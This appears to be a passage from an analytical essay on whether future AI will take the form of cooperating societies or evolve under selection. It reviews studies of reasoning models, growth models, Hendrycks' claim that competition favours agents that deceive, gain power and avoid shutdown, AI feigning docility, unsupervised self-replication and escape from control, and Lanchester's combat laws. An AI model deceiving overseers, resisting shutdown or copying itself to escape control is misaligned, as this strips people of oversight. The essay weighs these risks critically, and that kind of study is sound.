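2. Language models learn from the record of human social life, so AI continues the same series.
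3. The best reasoning models already work by holding something like a debate with themselves.
4. So the next rise will come from large societies of AI systems and people.

As evidence for the first step, they cite the growth of primate intelligence with social group size, the growth of knowledge through language, and the later growth of writing, law and bureaucracy. They consider the Sumerian grain accounting system more intelligent than the scribe, who kept the accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They expect people and AI systems to combine in many ways, such as one person directing many agents or one AI serving many people. An agent with a hard task might copy itself, give each copy part of the work and then merge the results.

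Evans and colleagues also doubt that human feedback, the main way developers now shape a model's behaviour, can keep billions of agents safe. They compare it to a parent correcting a child. Human societies also rely on institutions such as courts, where the roles of judge and attorney stay the same whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for AI, including government AI systems that audit those used by companies and other branches of government.

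The historical step is the weakest part of the argument. The usual explanation for the link between group size and primate intelligence is that keeping track of many companions favoured individuals with better brains. If so, social life improved individual brains, but Evans and colleagues say these episodes were not improvements of that kind. Writing and bureaucracy are better examples, but people's brains stayed much the same throughout, so these cases cannot show what would have happened if brains had improved as well. Individual AI models are improving quickly, so a society of agents could grow in importance while most of the gain still came from better models.

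### Debate inside a single model

The evidence for the third step comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Kim and colleagues collected these chains of thought from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields. They compared them with the output of ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, which had the same starting points but not the same training in reasoning.

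Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked each text for signs of conversation. The table shows how many percentage points more often these signs appeared in the reasoning models' texts, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text.

| Sign of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
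| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 also produced more of this text on harder problems. In its text for one chemistry problem, Gemini counted five voices, one of which kept questioning the others' assumptions. Gemini was reasonably good at this counting. When Kim and colleagues gave it real debates with the speakers' names removed, its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers.

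To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Researchers can separate a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which tends to be active in a certain kind of text. One feature was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The team varied its strength while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target by combining given numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

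They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, although this was not rewarded. Models first trained on example dialogues learned faster than models first trained on the same solutions written as monologues, reaching 38% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28%. With a different base model, the gap was wider, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps.

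These experiments are good evidence that writing in the form of a debate can help a model reason, but much weaker evidence about societies. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results far more often, which a person working alone can do too. Randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random features of other kinds, so most of the large gain seems to come from the surprise feature rather than from conversation in general. Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks, but the interventions were on small models, mostly with an arithmetic game, and Kim and colleagues had only statistical associations for the large models.

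The voices in a chain of thought also lack the independent information that makes the scouts useful. Each scout has seen something that most of the others have not, while the voices all come from the same parameters and read the same text. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind that simulates a group. If one model can get the benefits of debate without any partners, their result may even support the idea of a single powerful mind, which Evans and colleagues reject.

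### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson has a different reason to expect broad growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), he modelled total world output over the past two million years. Most of his figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population because consumption per person was roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced only the oldest population estimates with newer ones. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth fit the data well, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

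| What grew | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

On Hanson's account, a new way of growing starts in a small part of the economy and expands at its own faster rate until it sets the pace for the whole. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before farming dominated. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy was doubling about once a century. Hanson tentatively suggests that industry grew out of a new way for specialists to share knowledge. He also considers that a new way of growing may need an economy of a certain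 size, or that a larger economy may get more chances to discover one. Either would make the whole economy matter more than any single inventor.

The transitions were not equally abrupt. Hanson combines the output of an old mode, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, as

total = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is large, the total is close to whichever output is larger, so growth changes suddenly as *y* overtakes *x*. When *a* is close to zero, the change is slow. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers competed with hunters for land, while farming and industry helped each other.

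To extrapolate, suppose that the next mode speeds up growth by as much as industry did. An industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so:

329 weeks / 144 = 2.3 weeks

The earlier speed-ups give doubling times of 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. Hanson's dates for the change vary much more, from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past mode he uses and how he counts its growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he later forecast more loosely that within a century or so the economy would shift to doubling every month or faster. Growth through a whole economy is therefore not necessarily slow. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more about who will be growing than about how fast.

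The series has 54 data points, but the forecast rests on only three speed-ups, one of which compares brain size with economic output. Hanson acknowledges that the early data are poor. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that Hanson and nearly everyone else in the field never systematically tested how well their models fit. The forecast also depends heavily on which of Hanson's two models is used. The alternative to his preferred model adds four exponential curves together and fits almost as well, but its forecasts for the next doubling time range from about 0.05 to 4 years. Given only the data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. In the abstract of another version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster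 mode.

His preferred model implied that growth should be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or almost 12% a year. World output has instead grown by about 3% a year since then, which doubles it in a little over 20 years.

World totals also cannot show how widely growth spread, because they would look the same whether every region grew richer or only one did. In Hanson's own explanation of the farming transition, farmers took over land that hunters had used. If the next transition follows that precedent, it could displace those who still depend on the older economy.

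### Jumps inside single brains

Several important steps in the evolution of intelligence happened without any new social unit. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose five transitions in the wiring of nervous systems:

1. A loose net of nerves replaced chemical signals between cells, as in the freshwater animal hydra.
2. A central brain began to gather information and direct the body, as in flatworms.
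3. Signals began to loop back through the brain, as in insects.
4. Several looping systems came to work in parallel on the same information, as in vertebrates and octopuses.
5. Brains became able to represent and change their own flow of control, as in humans.

Each step made new abilities possible. In a brain without loops, a signal passes through once and is gone. Loops can keep it active, so an insect can learn that one event follows another after a delay. Barron and colleagues think that loops may have first been useful because a network that reuses neurons needs fewer of them, and that the new abilities came later. They stress that these explanations are speculative, since brains do not fossilise, and they leave open whether the last step needed language.

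The claim that intelligence always comes from groups can help predict the form of AI only if "groups" means groups of separate minds, and the loops in an insect's brain are a counterexample to that version. Evans and colleagues could reply that a brain is itself a society of cells. But then a single giant AI would also count as a group, because it too consists of many simple parts, and a forecaster could no longer use the claim to judge whether to expect one powerful system or many.

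### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky doubts that human groups are good at combining thought. His example is the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and a team called "the World". More than 50,000 people chose the World's moves by voting on the internet, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The World had tens of thousands of times as many neurons as Kasparov, but they were in separate heads, and people can share only a small part of what they think.

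Kasparov said that he had never put so much effort into a game, though hardly any of the voters could have troubled him alone. The team was therefore far stronger than its typical member, but much weaker than its size would suggest. This shortfall came partly from the voting, which gave beginners as much say as experts. Bees have a better method, since scouts from better sites dance longer. Chess is also an unusually bad task for a crowd, because every move has to fit into a single plan. Other tasks, such as building a jet airliner, need a group because one person could not finish them even in forty years.

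For AI, the example can support either side. If minds lose most of their power when they work together by talking, one larger mind may outperform many smaller ones. But human groups lose so much partly because speech is slow. If AI systems can copy skills directly, as Yudkowsky thinks they might, groups of them could gain more from adding members than human groups ever have.

### When copies act as one agent

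In 2010 Shulman considered what would happen if people could run human minds as software and copy them cheaply. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that cared only about the group's goal would accept deletion once its task was done, whereas an employer must allow for an ordinary worker's private interests.

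A company can already run thousands of instances of a model with identical parameters. In Hamilton's terms these instances are clones, which makes them more like the cells of a body than the citizens of a town. The agent that Evans and colleagues describe, which copies itself, hands out work and merges the results, could equally be seen as one agent rather than many, and the difference would matter little to anyone competing with it.

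Copies of a model can have different aims, however, even though their parameters are identical. Cells cooperate because selection has long favoured bodies whose cells did so, and copies have no such history. A developer can tell one copy to bargain for a buyer and another to bargain for the seller. The goals they learned in training would determine whether they dropped these roles and cooperated if they had a larger common interest.

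Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 scouts each have a 60% chance of being right about a question with two answers. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. If they are perfect copies that see the same evidence and make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, no more often than one alone. Real copies fall in between, because developers can give them different information and some of their errors are random. Their similarity makes them easy to coordinate, but it also removes much of the benefit of asking more than one.

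This is a serious problem for the proposal that AI systems should audit one another. Evans and colleagues give the example of a labour department's AI checking a company's hiring system for bias, and they want the government's systems to have distinct values. But if the auditor and the hiring system run on the same underlying model, the auditor may well share the bias it is meant to detect.

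## The case that selection among AI systems will shape them as it shaped organisms

The copies of an AI model have no evolutionary history like that of the cells in a body, but some researchers think they will soon have one. Developers and users already copy some AI systems widely, modify them, and abandon others. If this process works like natural selection, the character of future AI may depend more on which systems spread than on what anyone intended.

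### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differing success. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), argues that AI systems meet all three.

AI models are easier to copy than any organism, because a model is a file. The copies are so exact that copying errors produce almost no variation, so people supply it instead. Companies train different models, and their customers adapt these with further training, new instructions or extra tools. Inheritance is obvious when a developer starts from an existing model and adjusts its parameters. Training a new model from scratch involves a looser form of inheritance, because the developer still reuses network designs, data and training methods that worked before. Systems also differ in success, because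 users adopt some and drop others.

Many things meet these conditions. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft built its successor on the technology behind its rival, Chrome. To predict what AI will be like, we need to know which traits lead to more copies. An equation named after George Price makes this precise. In its simplest form, when offspring match their parents exactly:

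change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI agents cut corners (*z* = 1) and half do not (*z* = 0). If the corner-cutters leave 1.2 copies for every copy the others leave, their share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. If they leave 0.8 because customers complain, their share falls to 44.4%. The equation holds for agents, animals and browsers, but it does not determine whether corner-cutters leave more copies than the others.

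### Hendrycks on competition among developers

Hendrycks expects that it will pay. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and armies that give AI agents more freedom will get more done, and those that hold back will lose ground.
2. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will often do better.
3. Competitors will copy whatever does best.
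4. After many generations, the most influential agents will be ones that deceive people, gain power and avoid being switched off.

Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads them at the expense of others. Lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene for sparing those cubs would not last long, though no lion intends to spread its genes. Similarly, an AI that a company relies on for its daily operations is hard to remove, so it will tend to outlast one that is easy to turn off. Animals mostly help relatives or those who may return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that AI systems far more capable than people would have either reason to help us. He also thinks a few careful developers would make little difference, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

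His historical evidence is that developers have moved from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect, to large neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish systems, because developers chose neural networks for doing what users wanted.

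### Dogs, airliners and domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The broad sense covers anything that meets the conditions, including dog breeding. The narrow sense covers only selection in which nobody decides which animals reproduce, and this is the process that made wild animals selfish. Dog breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result.

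Boudry and Friederich therefore think the main question is who controls reproduction. They consider today's AI domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and retire. AI would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition could then produce dangerous, power-seeking systems.

They claim that AI will have the traits its breeders select for, and that selfishness needn't be one of them. They call such AI "domesticated", but they don't mean that it would be safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

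Hendrycks would answer that competition leaves breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has many more uses and its developers understand it less well.

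Aviation shows that competition can favour safety when customers die in the accidents and crashes are widely reported. But an AI that quietly breaks the law for its owner harms someone else, and the owner may be pleased with the results. The domestication argument is a good reply to the claim that competition automatically produces selfishness, but it is less reassuring about harmful traits that buyers want or fail to notice.

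An AI might also work out how people select AI systems, then pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the AI already has selfish aims to hide, so it doesn't explain how selection would have produced them. That is correct, but the aims could have arisen in some other way during training, and human selection would then fail to remove them. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, though they would not call it Darwinian.

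### The Darwin Gödel Machine and Tierra

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. In the abstract, they distinguish two kinds of AI evolution. In breeder scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection comes from an open environment, and human control erodes. The two kinds correspond closely to domesticated and feral evolution, and researchers have run computer experiments of both.

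The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breeds coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. It started with a single agent. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analysed the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code, which created a new agent. The system kept the new agent only if it could still edit code.

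After 80 rounds, performance on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a way of reviewing their own proposed solutions. Zhang and colleagues got worse results from two other versions, one in which the agent making the changes never improved and one that always built on the latest agent instead of choosing from an archive.

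People controlled the selection throughout. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and fixed the rules for picking parents and keeping offspring, and the language model inside the agents never changed. Some later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Another, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search using whole branches of the family tree rather than single agents.

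Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that an agent's chance of reproducing depended largely on its scores on tests that people had set. He is right about this experiment, but the later systems show that developers are willing to hand over more of the process.

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated ecosystem. He wrote a program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself and placed it in a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. The copies competed for processor time and memory, much as organisms compete for energy and space. They varied because the simulated computer occasionally made mistakes. Ray gave them no goal and no test to pass.

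Shorter programs soon appeared, since fewer instructions take less time to copy. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. Parasites also evolved that had no copying code and used a neighbour's. Some hosts became immune, and hyper-parasites began to steal processor time. Ray also describes groups of programs that could reproduce only by cooperating, and cheats that then invaded these groups.

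Nobody planned any of this, so Tierra is good evidence that unsupervised copying and competition can lead to exploitation, even among programs with no intelligence. It is not evidence that such competition makes programs cleverer. Much larger programs appeared, the largest with over 23,000 instructions, but they quickly went extinct.

Ray used a simulated computer partly to keep his programs from escaping as viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He also thought that programs for real computers might be unable to evolve much, because almost any random change breaks them. Language models make this fragility less of a protection. A language model wrote the changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and enough of them worked to more than double its scores in 80 attempts.

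### Imperfect control and the record of malware

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that incomplete control of evolving AI would select for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and 100 of them have a feature that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones:

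| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After 1 clean-up | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After 2 clean-ups | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After 3 clean-ups | 1 | 12 or 13 | over 90% |

If the survivors multiply, the next clean-up will work far less well. But the clean-ups also removed nearly all the copies, so if none had been able to hide at first, few would have been left in which that ability could arise. Fast and thorough control is therefore valuable even when imperfect.

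Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to stamp out, and notes that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he expects a long contest with no final winner. Computer viruses have competed with antivirus software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. PNAS published a shorter version of his case as a commentary in July 2026.

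The record of malware is less reassuring than it seems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so they don't evolve and people have to write any improvements. Decades of malware therefore show that defenders can keep up with human programmers, not that they can keep up with programs that improve themselves. Survival also doesn't rule out severe harm, since a host species can survive a parasite that kills a large part of it.

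*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Testers can observe only the behaviour of a complex system, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails badly in one task out of 10 million, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers give the system a billion tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

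Müller and colleagues also point to reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, or have exploited security flaws to do so without authorisation. They appeal to the precautionary principle because some experts think society could collapse. Under this principle, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged dogs by outward traits for millennia while knowing nothing about genes. He also thinks the precautionary principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to many deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. He doubts that language models really deceive. A moth's genes benefit when its deceptive wing markings work, but he thinks a language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools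 anyone.

Boudry goes too far on this last point. As Hendrycks observes, people reward AI systems for answers they believe to be right, so a model that tells them what they expect can do better than an honest one. Breeders can therefore select for a kind of deception without wanting it. The comparison with dogs is also no rebuttal to the argument about rare failures, because a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it, whereas a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy.

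The two sides are closer on policy than on theory, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They differ mainly over how near such agents are, which they have so far judged largely by intuition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest inspecting each system for five properties instead:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its instructions, memory or tools last and pass to later versions.
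- It has some way of producing such changes.
- Something, such as a benchmark or the market, favours some versions over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for instance by using cloud computers.

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions. A system with all five could become a lineage whether or not anyone thinks of it as alive.

### Futures that nobody chose

People could also lose control of AI evolution without any system escaping. Anyone can download and modify the models that some companies release openly. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, who bred them in many different directions.

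Thousands of separate choices can lead to an outcome that almost none of the people making them would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls this an evolutionary future if competition is the cause. The historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease.

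Digital minds might go through something similar. If people could copy and modify them easily, competition might favour those that worked hardest, and the minds could lose any trait that didn't help them work. Assadi takes an extreme case from Bostrom, in which the minds are no longer conscious.

Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future:

1. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give a competitive advantage.
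2. Failing that, countries could coordinate closely enough to do the same.
3. Failing both, defence could be so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors.

Suppose each of these three has a 40% chance of happening if the ones before it do not. The chance that none happens is then 0.6³, or about 22%. To bring that below 1%, each would need a chance of almost 80%. Assadi offers no estimate, and uses the calculation only to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility that none happens.

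The domestication argument does not answer this one, because Assadi allows that people may control every act of copying. But even without the three safeguards, competition might not decide everything. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some economic cost, and competitors have not displaced them. Assadi grants that modern wealth allows such choices but doubts this will last, since population growth may eventually use up the surplus. AI could also help people choose their future, if they gave it lasting goals and it kept to them.

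### One individual made of people and AI

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2023) considers a future in which people no longer act as breeders of AI but form a single unit of selection with it. This would be a major transition like the one that joined cells into bodies. Rainey argues that it would need little more than a rule about inheritance. If children received AI devices with algorithms copied from their parents' devices, each pairing of person and device would resemble the parental one. Pairings that did well would leave more descendants, and selection would start to act on the two together.

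An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can create selection on groups. Researchers put equal amounts of green and red bacteria in each of 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 wells closest to an even mix and used each to start two new wells. Both colours survived under this rule. The green bacteria grew faster, and when the researchers picked wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. The bacteria did not need to cooperate at the start, because the rule made each colour's survival depend on the other's.

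Rainey developed the idea with Michael Hochberg in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey concedes that current language models persist and receive updates but do not reproduce independently. Businesses might offer another route to reproduction. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system and hire new staff to work with it, creating a descendant of the company.

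Humans might not be the dominant partner in such a union. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey argues that humans could end up in a similar position even though they created AI. This is only a possibility, because it depends on inheritance rules that no society has adopted. Even then, the union might not be a single mind. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual needs further organisation to become a cognitive one.

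### Form depends on who selects, speed on what varies

The form AI takes depends mainly on how systems are selected for copying. Developers who select systems by testing them, as breeders select animals, get systems that do well on the tests, along with any flaws the tests miss. An open environment favours systems that spread and survive, including by cheating if that works. These predictions are little help in estimating speed, which depends on the length of a generation, the amount of variation and how large an advantage the favoured systems have.

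Suppose 1% of a population has a trait that lets its bearers leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. To reach 99%, the trait needs

ln(99 × 99) / ln(1.1) ≈ 96 generations

| What reproduces | Assumed generation | Time to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings of people and AI | 25 years | 2,400 years |
| Large models | 6 months | 48 years |
| The instructions and tools of an agent | 1 day | about 3 months |
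| Small programs that copy themselves | 1 minute | about an hour and a half |

Hendrycks imagines several AI generations passing within minutes. That is realistic for small programs like those in Tierra, but not for models that take months to train.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have other reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could pass on traits it acquires during use and could improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. It could also borrow whole functions, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might predict which function it needs in order to spread and then look for suitable code.

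These are good reasons to expect rapid change, but they also make AI less like the organisms the argument started from. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as it involves more borrowing between lineages, large redesigns and foresight. They suspect that a superintelligent AI would plan its own development rather than be shaped by blind selection. The pace of biological evolution would then be no guide to the AI's rate of improvement, which would depend on its skill as a designer.

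Selection could continue even among designed systems, however. If several AI systems redesigned themselves and competed with nobody in control, the designs that spread best would still become the most common. Tierra's parasites would then remain a useful warning about the form of AI, even if AI changed far too quickly for biology to provide evidence about its speed.

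## What arms races and past wars show about skill against strength and numbers

The hosts and parasites in Tierra kept changing because each was part of the other's environment. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that much of evolution works this way. He had plotted how long groups of related species last in the fossil record, and found that old groups were about as likely to die out as young ones. If species steadily got better at surviving, the old groups should have done better. Van Valen argued that a species' rivals, predators and parasites improve too, so it has to keep adapting just to hold its place. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who runs as fast as she can to stay where she is.

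Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described such contests as arms races in 1979. Suppose foxes become faster. Slow rabbits die at a higher rate, so selection for speed in rabbits gets stronger. The foxes are eating well, so even a slow fox can raise cubs, and selection for speed in foxes gets weaker. The rabbits catch up and the pressures shift back. Both animals can become much faster in a short time while the share of chases that end in a kill hardly changes.

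One side in an arms race can face stronger selection than the other. Dawkins and Krebs pointed out that the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses one chase can still breed, so selection is stronger on the rabbit. Selection for defences is also weak when the enemy is rare. Most small fish never meet an anglerfish, for example, so few of them die from failing to recognise its lure.

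Sometimes one side wins outright. Some newts in western North America carry a nerve poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. In 2008 Charles Hanifin and two colleagues reported that at about a third of the places they sampled, the snakes were far too resistant for the local newts to harm them. In other cases the loser never had time to adapt. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and within about forty years wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without any such predator.

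An arms race stays balanced only if the side that falls behind survives long enough to catch up. Foxes, rabbits and defenders against malware have all had that time. A war can end before the loser gets a second try, so the size of the advantage needed to win on the first try matters more.

### Lanchester's two laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published simple equations for how two forces wear each other down. Johnson and MacKay (2015) derive two laws from them in *Fight the power*. Let *m* and *n* be the numbers still fighting on each side, and *M* and *N* the starting numbers. Let *a* be the rate at which each member of the first force kills opponents, and *b* the same rate for the second.

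Suppose first that the forces meet along a narrow front where only *l* fighters from each side can fight at a time. Then:

d*m*/d*t* = −*b* × *l*  and  d*n*/d*t* = −*a* × *l*

Dividing one equation by the other removes *l* and leaves d*m*/d*n* = *b*/*a*, so the two sides' losses stay in a fixed ratio. The first force wins if

*a* × *M* > *b* × *N*

This is the linear law. Now suppose that everyone can attack at once, as riflemen can in the open. Each side's losses then depend on how many opponents are still firing:

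d*m*/d*t* = −*b* × *n*  and  d*n*/d*t* = −*a* × *m*

Dividing again gives *a* × *m* d*m* = *b* × *n* d*n*. Adding up the losses over the whole battle, the first force wins if

*a* × *M*² > *b* × *N*²

This is the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force strikes more blows and also spreads the enemy's blows over more people.

If 100 fighters face 1,000, then under the linear law each of the 100 must be ten times as good as an opponent to force a draw. Under the square law, each must be a hundred times as good, because each has to kill ten opponents while all ten are attacking.

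The same arithmetic shows how much a good plan can help. Johnson and MacKay imagine 100 fighters meeting 100 equally good opponents who arrive in two groups of 50, one after the other. Under the square law, the united force has 87 fighters left after the first fight and 71 after the second. If 1,000 opponents arrive in *p* equal groups, 100 fighters need an advantage of only 100/*p*. They need a tenfold advantage against ten groups and no advantage against a hundred.

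Skill also matters more when fighters grapple than when they shoot. A stronger ant kills faster and is harder to kill, while a better rifle doesn't protect its owner from bullets. *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) adds this effect to the equations, as well as the possibility that the tenth attacker adds less than the second. The table shows how much the first change can matter.

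| Kind of fight | Individual advantage needed against ten times as many |
|---|---|
| Everyone can attack at once (square law) | 100 times |
| Only equal numbers can fight at a time (linear law) | 10 times |
| As in the linear law, but ability protects as much as it kills | about 3.2 times |

The last figure is the square root of ten because an advantage in ability counts twice in that kind of fight. In theory, then, the advantage in ability that a small force needs varies about thirtyfold with the kind of fight.

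### Ants, termites and the battles of the Second World War

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested whether terrain affects battles between a few strong fighters and many weak ones. They put 20 large Australian meat ants against up to 200 small Argentine ants, which always lose to a meat ant in single combat. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers and others in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, where it is harder for a crowd to surround one opponent. In *Ant warfare*, they describe a similar result in the video game *Age of Empires II*. A small army of elite knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on open ground, and nine knights could beat up to 70 when water broke up the battlefield.

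These experiments confirm that open ground helps the larger side, but they don't show that strength grows with the square of numbers. Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, came closer to testing that. They staged 27 battles between termite colonies, with 40 workers against 10 or 25 against 25, and counted the deaths over time. The larger side's advantage was smaller than the square law predicts. Videos also did not support Lanchester's explanation. Each termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates nearby.

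Other animals give a similarly mixed picture. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses. A group's chance of winning rose most with the number of males and the age of its oldest male, who had probably fought more often than the rest. Among vervet monkeys, according to *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, bigger groups spread out more, and groups that were more spread out were less likely to win, as some members may be too far away to help.

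The square law fits human battles even less well. It had early support from a 1954 study of Iwo Jima, where the equations matched American casualties reasonably well. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) then examined 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. Under the square law, doubling one side's relative numbers should roughly halve its relative losses, and under the linear law it should make no difference. On Fain's fitted line, doubling a side's relative numbers raised its relative losses by about half. An earlier study of battles between 1618 and 1905 had found much the same thing. It seems more likely that commanders send more men against positions that are hard to take than that soldiers become deadlier as their comrades fall, which is what the result would mean if taken literally. The points were also so scattered that no straight line described them well,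 and the ratio of forces was a poor guide to who won.

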